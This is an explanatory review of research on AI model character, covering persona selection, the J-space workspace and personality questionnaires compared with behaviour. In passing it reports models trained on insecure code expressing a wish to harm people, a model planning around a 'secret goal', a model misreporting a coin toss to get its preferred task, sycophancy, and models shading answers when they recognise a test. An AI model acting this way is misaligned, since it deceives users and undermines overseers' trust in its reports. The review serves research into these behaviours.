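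Their theory explains some otherwise puzzling results. Models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests began to express a wish to harm people, although nothing in the code mentioned harm. According to the theory, someone who secretly sabotages code is likely to be malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. When the requests asked for insecure code, training on the same answers did not have this effect, because writing insecure code on request is merely obedient.

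Evidence also comes from inside models, where Lu and colleagues found a direction, the Assistant Axis, with the Assistant near one end, close to helpful human professionals. Steering a model toward the other end made it respond as if it were not an AI assistant. The axis existed before post-training, which supports the idea of selection. But emotional conversations could move a model away from the Assistant's position, so the character seems less stable than a person's.

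Sofroniew and colleagues found a related change in emotion vectors when they compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its pretrained version just before each answer. Post-training had made vectors such as "brooding" and "reflective" more active and those such as "playful" and "spiteful" less active. The shifts were very similar for neutral and upsetting questions (correlation 0.90). This overall shift is closer to a character trait than any single vector is, because it persists across situations.

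The character is not entirely human, however. When researchers made Claude Opus 4 begin an answer by mentioning a secret goal, it continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. Models also make mistakes that few people would, such as saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the network's limited ability to portray a human-like character. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because behaviour that is not human-like can be explained as poor portrayal instead of counting against the theory.

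They leave open whether the network has goals of its own. At one extreme, it is a neutral simulator and all the goals belong to its characters. At the other, it is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons, as Yudkowsky and Soares suspect. In one experiment, a user's message told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin toss would decide whether it got a task it liked or a harmful one it disliked, and the model had to complete the user's sentence with the result. It gave the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. The pretrained version usually gave each about the same probability. This result is hard to place between the two extremes, because the Assistant's preferences may have affected how the network completed the user's sentence, or post-training may have given the network preferences that don't depend on the character.

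The evidence supports a human-like character only in the sense that the Assistant's traits help predict what a model will do. *Persona selection model*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, goes further and says the company would not know how to train an assistant that was not human-like. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, an outside analysis, points out that the effect of any safety training depends on how much of a model's behaviour the persona explains, which nobody has measured. Longer reinforcement learning could reduce that share. Networks that learned chess from random weights, with no human games to imitate, play to win without having a persona.

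### A workspace-like structure

Anthropic's work on a "global workspace" is about how a model is organised, whichever character it plays. According to global workspace theory, specialised systems do most of the brain's processing unconsciously. A small part of the information enters a shared workspace, where many systems can use it, and people can then report it and reason with it.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar by finding the representations that a model is ready to put into words. Let h(ℓ, t) be the activity in layer ℓ at token t. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in this activity would change the final layer at the same token or a later one, t′. It then averages the effect over 1,000 texts:

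J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Applying J(ℓ) to the activity at one moment gives a ranked list of words that this activity tends to make the model output, now or later. The averaging picks out a general tendency to output a word, whatever the current text. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the set of patterns made from a few such words at a time.

The model used these representations for reasoning as well as for preparing words. When it had to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, 9 and then 7 appeared in the J-space. In another experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When questioned, the model said the passage was in French and gave the franc as the country's old currency. But it continued the passage in Spanish, so its automatic handling of the language did not depend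 on the J-space. Suppressing the J-space left the model fluent but made it worse at complex reasoning.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory, call the finding a landmark in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Anthropic invited the commentary, and some of their questions led to new analyses. They also describe important differences:

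- *Entry.* In people, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness either triggers a sudden, widespread response or fades. The first draft of the study did not show such a switch. Later analyses found that the J-space settles on one reading of ambiguous evidence, which is a partial match.
- *Capacity.* The J-space can hold about 25 word-like concepts at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory. Many of the 25 overlap, and a later count found about six separate ideas.
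- *Mechanism.* The theory expects the brain to have special neurons with long connections and activity that sustains itself. The J-space shares its units with everything else in the layer, and a transformer largely lacks such self-sustaining activity.

Dehaene and Naccache add that the model has no body and no lasting memory of events. In the same document, Neel Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, partially replicates the result on an open model, so the evidence does not come only from Anthropic's models.

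The workspace is evidence of a human-like function, since a small set of representations supports both report and flexible reasoning. It provides little evidence about character. Gurnee and colleagues found that post-training adds the Assistant's point of view to the J-space, and that concern for the user appears while the model is still reading the message, but the workspace would work the same way for a kind or a cruel character. The workspace also does not establish the experience that Hammond considers possible. The researchers take no position on that, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explainer, says the work does not show whether such experience is present or absent.

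It is also unclear whether the workspace comes from human text. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a network benefits from writing an intermediate result once, in a form that many of its parts can read. If so, any network that has to reason in several steps might develop a workspace, whatever it learned from. Researchers could look for an equivalent structure in a transformer trained only on chess games. Finding one would support the idea that similar problems lead to similar solutions and weaken the case that a language model's workspace comes from human text.

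## Personality questionnaires given to language models

Many researchers have also looked for a human-like character in language models by giving them the personality questionnaires that psychologists use with people. The larger assistant models answer consistently, but in most tests their answers about themselves have predicted their behavior poorly.

### Traits, factor analysis and what makes a good test

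A personality trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and behave in a certain way. For example, someone who talks a lot at parties, at work and to strangers is probably extraverted, though talking a lot at one party may just reflect a good mood. Most studies of models use the *Big Five* traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other unpleasant emotions).

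Psychologists derived these five from language. According to the lexical hypothesis, people have words for the differences between them that matter most, so a long list of personality adjectives should cover the main traits. Psychologists had people rated on such adjectives and used *factor analysis* to find which ratings rise and fall together. The method treats each rating as a sum of a few unobserved factors, each multiplied by a weight called a loading, plus a remainder specific to that adjective:

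rating = (loading 1 × factor 1) + (loading 2 × factor 2) + … + remainder

If "talkative" has a loading of 0.8 on one factor, "energetic" has a loading of 0.7 on the same factor, and neither depends on any other factor, the two ratings should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations, and the researcher names each factor after the adjectives with the highest loadings.

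A good questionnaire is *reliable*, meaning that it gives consistent results. A common measure of reliability, Cronbach's alpha, depends on the number of items and how strongly the answers to them correlate. With ten items and an average correlation of 0.3, alpha is (10 × 0.3) / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 0.81, so a long questionnaire can be reliable even if its items are only loosely related.

A test also needs *validity*, which means that it measures what it is supposed to measure. A clock stuck at noon is consistent but doesn't tell the time. Scores on a valid test of agreeableness should correlate strongly with scores on other tests of agreeableness (convergent validity), correlate less with scores on tests of other traits (discriminant validity) and predict related outcomes, such as less aggression (criterion validity).

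### The case for testing models this way

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44. Reliability and validity are calculated from many respondents' answers, but each model is only one respondent, so the researchers made 1,250 versions of the prompt by combining 50 short biographies, five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the answer options. They showed each statement separately and recorded the answer the model gave the highest probability.

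Scores on the two questionnaires agreed much more closely in models with post-training. The average correlation between scores for the same trait was 0.00 in the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 that had only learned to predict text, 0.82 in the chat version of the same model, and 0.90 in GPT-4o. Learning to predict human writing was therefore not enough to produce a coherent profile, although a model without post-training may just be bad at filling in questionnaires.

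The researchers could also change the profile by describing a character with adjectives such as "silent" or "talkative", using words such as "a bit" or "extremely" to set nine levels of each trait. In 11 of the 12 models tested, the requested level and the questionnaire score correlated at 0.80 or more on average. Four models then wrote social media posts from the same descriptions, and separate software estimated the personality expressed in the posts. These estimates correlated at 0.67 with the questionnaire scores, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

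The same description shaped both the answers and the posts, so a model told to be extremely anxious would agree that it worries a lot and then write worried posts. The figure of 0.67 is therefore good evidence that a model can play a described character consistently, but it doesn't mean that models know themselves better than people do. A peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in 2025. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, published by St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García presents the method as a way to test how well an evaluation predicts behaviour in the real world, though such a test needs behaviour that the prompt has not already specified.

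### Early objections

Other researchers doubted that the questionnaires measured traits in models at all. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reviews their objections. Gupta and colleagues found that reordering the options or rewording the prompt could give the same model nearly opposite profiles. Salecha and colleagues found that as models answered more questions, their scores moved up to 1.2 standard deviations towards the socially desirable end of each trait. The shift was larger in more capable models, which apparently identified the questions as a test.

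Dorner and colleagues found that models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. The answers did not group into five traits as people's do, even where Cronbach's alpha was high. Showing each statement separately, as Serapio-García and colleagues did, keeps earlier questions from affecting a model's answers, but it doesn't stop the model from agreeing with everything.

Contreras gave the 44-item questionnaire to 25 newer models and saw the effect of this tendency. The extraversion scale had an alpha of 0.93 when it included only items for which agreement means more extraversion, but 0.17 when it also included the reversed items.

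### *The Personality Illusion*

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared models' answers with their behaviour. They used the 44-item questionnaire and another on self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and pursue goals. They then gave the models text versions of four psychological tasks, for which research on people suggests how traits and behaviour should be related:

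| Task | What the model does | Behaviour measured | Example of a link expected from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, some of which carry penalties | Number of cards | More extraversion, more risk |
| Implicit bias | Pairs names from two social groups with good and bad words | Strength of the bias | More self-regulation, less bias |
| Honesty | Answers factual questions and rates its confidence twice | Whether confidence matches accuracy, and whether the two ratings agree | More conscientiousness, better-judged confidence |
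| Sycophancy | Answers a moral dilemma, then sees a user's opposing view and answers again | How often it switches | More agreeableness, more switching |

Post-training made the models' self-reports look more like those of a person with a stable personality. Six post-trained models scored higher on openness and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism, than their pretrained versions. Their answers also varied less between repeated runs on five of the six traits. Their self-regulation scores were more strongly related to their Big Five scores, mostly in the same directions as in people.

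The models' behaviour didn't follow the same pattern. Across 12 post-trained models, only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction expected from people, compared with 50% by chance. The largest Qwen model did better, with 82% of its links in the expected direction, but no other model was clearly above chance.

This test was hard to pass because Han and colleagues looked for links within each model, across 27 combinations of system prompt, random seed and temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its words). Much of the variation in a model's answers was therefore noise, and there was little reason to expect it to match the noise in a separate conversation.

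Their persona experiment avoids this problem because it changed the self-reports a great deal. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but had a weak and inconsistent effect on sycophancy. Telling them to be self-controlled raised their self-regulation scores without reliably changing how many cards they turned over. A persona instruction may affect the style of a model's writing more than its choices. The effect probably depends on the task, though, since *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) reports effects on tests of ability and safety. Steering with persona vectors, which doesn't depend on self-report, can also change behaviour.

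### A questionnaire written for language models

The predictions may have been poor because the Big Five describes human traits and misses some of the ways models differ, such as how often they refuse harmless requests. In June 2026, Contreras tested this possibility with 300 new items about the behaviour of language models. 240 were statements such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", and in the other 60, the model chose between responses to a described situation.

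Contreras gave every item 30 times to each of 25 models from 17 developers, starting a new conversation each time. Factor analysis of the 240 statements produced five factors largely distinct from the Big Five. The factors were nearly the same in the first and last 15 runs, and Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each.

To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary requests, four for each factor, and collected five answers to each from every model, or 2,500 in all. One was a request for restaurant recommendations, worded to invite a strong opinion. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the answers on all five factors. Three language models also rated all the answers except those from their own developers' models.

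| Factor | What a high score means | Self-report and human ratings | Same, corrected for unreliability | Human and judge ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Keeps to the request and withholds judgement | −0.10 | −0.18 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious and refuses unclear requests | −0.14 | −0.18 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
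| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, introductions and offers of help | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Ratings by people and by the judge models correlated much more strongly, at 0.51 on average, so the models did differ in ways that observers could recognise. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Self-reported verbosity also correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote.

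Self-reported responsiveness matched the judge models' ratings (0.53) better than it matched people's ratings (0.18). Self-reports and judge ratings may both reflect the same picture of how a helpful assistant sounds, in which case their agreement would be poor evidence that either is right. But the difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras did not correct for comparing five factors.

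### Correcting for unreliable measurements

A low correlation can also come from noisy ratings. Like the noise ceiling for brain scores, the reliability of the two measures limits how high the correlation can be. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by that limit:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of self-report × reliability of ratings)

Contreras estimated the reliability of the human ratings by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into two random halves, correlating the halves across models, and adjusting for the smaller number of ratings in each half. The result for verbosity was 0.31, while the self-reports had a reliability of 0.994. The highest expected correlation was therefore √(0.994 × 0.31) = 0.56. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.40 by this maximum gives a corrected correlation of 0.71.

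The correction makes the estimate larger but not more certain. Before correction, the confidence interval for verbosity was −0.18 to 0.70. Dividing both ends by 0.56 gives −0.32 to 1.25, which includes zero and extends past 1, the highest possible correlation. The result for guardedness is more informative, because its human ratings were the most reliable (0.62) and its corrected correlation was still −0.18.

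Even the result for guardedness is tentative, because only four of the 20 requests were meant to test caution. On those four, the correlation was 0.35, but there were few ratings and the confidence interval just included zero. Models' scores on the agree-or-disagree statements were unrelated to their scores on the described situations, even when both covered the same behaviour (average correlation −0.07). The questionnaire may therefore partly measure how a model responds to agree-or-disagree questions.

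### How well people's answers predict what they do

A correlation of 0.09 looks less bad when compared with correlations found in people. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour in people rarely exceeds about 0.20. For example, an extravert may stay quiet at a particular party because of a headache or dull company.

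Averaging over many acts removes much of this noise. Suppose a trait correlates at 0.2 with each of 20 acts, and the acts correlate at 0.1 with one another. The trait's correlation with the average of all 20 is then (20 × 0.2) / √(20 + 20 × 19 × 0.1) = 0.53. Contreras averaged each model's ratings over several answers, so 0.20 is probably too low a standard for that study. The correlation of 0.38 between people's questionnaires and their social media posts is a closer comparison, although the posts were not answers to set requests. The average correlation for models is well below that, and only the one for verbosity comes close.

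People's answers predict their behaviour better when the questions are specific. People's intentions to do a particular thing correlate at about 0.47 with whether they do it. Big Five questionnaires may therefore be the wrong tool for predicting what a model will do on one task.

### When self-report does predict behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues, several of whom worked on *The Personality Illusion*, tested this in the other June 2026 study. They gave 11 models the same four tasks and varied three things, with two options for each:

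- *The questionnaire.* It was either the Big Five or one based on the theory of planned behaviour, which explains an action by a person's intention, attitude to the action, sense of what others expect and sense of control. A Big Five item asks whether the model is cautious, while the more specific questionnaire asks whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in this game.
- *The conversation.* The model did the task either in the same conversation as the questionnaire or in a separate one.
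- *The source of variation.* The researchers varied either the model's settings, such as temperature, or the persona it was told to adopt, using 30 character descriptions.

The researchers never told the models to act consistently with their answers. Within the same conversation, the specific questionnaire predicted behaviour on three of the tasks. The average correlation was 0.40, which is within the range found between people's intentions and their behaviour. The Big Five questionnaire predicted almost nothing. Only three of its 88 correlations were significant, and two of those were in the wrong direction.

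The next table shows the results for the specific questionnaire, using the models' attitudes for honesty and their intentions for the other tasks. The last column shows how closely a model's behaviour matched between the two kinds of conversation, with the same settings.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas | Behaviour matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
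| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | No clear change | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the questionnaire seems to have changed the behaviour it was meant to predict. One version asked about deferring to others when uncertain, and another about judging independently. After being asked about one of these policies, models tended to follow it for the rest of the conversation. When the questionnaire and the behavioural test were in separate conversations, the models' self-reports stayed fairly similar, but their behaviour changed and no longer correlated with the self-reports. A developer who tested a model straight after asking about its sycophancy could therefore misjudge how it treats users, who don't begin with a questionnaire.

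The honesty result is the best evidence that a model's self-report can predict its behaviour in a separate conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues still call the result provisional, because the two versions of the honesty questionnaire did not describe opposite policies and so they could not run one of their checks.

On the implicit bias task, when a model expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias, its word pairings were more stereotyped. The researchers had expected a mismatch and compare it with people who try hard to suppress a bias. But in people the correlation is usually weak and positive, so the models' strong negative correlation is not a close match. The average of 0.40 leaves this task out, and including it lowers the average to 0.25.

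When the researchers pooled the tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.3, kept a clear positive correlation between self-reports and behaviour across separate conversations. Personas usually made a model's self-reports more consistent, but they didn't create a link to behaviour in any of the other nine.

In the two June studies, Contreras tested whether models that describe themselves differently also behave differently, while Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether changes in one model's answers accompany changes in its behaviour. Both results fit the idea that general self-descriptions predict behaviour poorly. Contreras's items were about language models, but most described general tendencies rather than what a model would do in a particular task.

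### What the answers can support

Questionnaire data can show that a model has a stable style of answering. In the 25-model study, scores from the first 15 runs correlated with scores from the last 15 at 0.965 or higher on every factor. That style may not carry over to other kinds of questions, let alone to tasks.

Researchers need to observe a model's behaviour before claiming that it has a trait visible in that behaviour. To measure caution, for example, they could collect the model's answers to many requests that call for caution and have people rate them. A questionnaire could replace this process with less work if it predicted those ratings in new conversations, but so far few questionnaires have done so.

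None of this evidence is relevant to whether a model resembles a brain. Psychologists derived the Big Five from the words people use to describe one another, without measuring any brains, and the factors describe differences between people rather than parts of a person. A model trained on text can learn that writers who call someone talkative often call them energetic too, which may be enough to reproduce the correlation in its questionnaire answers. A program that only looked up one person's stored answers would also have that person's exact profile.

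The gap between self-report and behaviour is no evidence against a resemblance either. People also misjudge themselves, and they do so with human brains.
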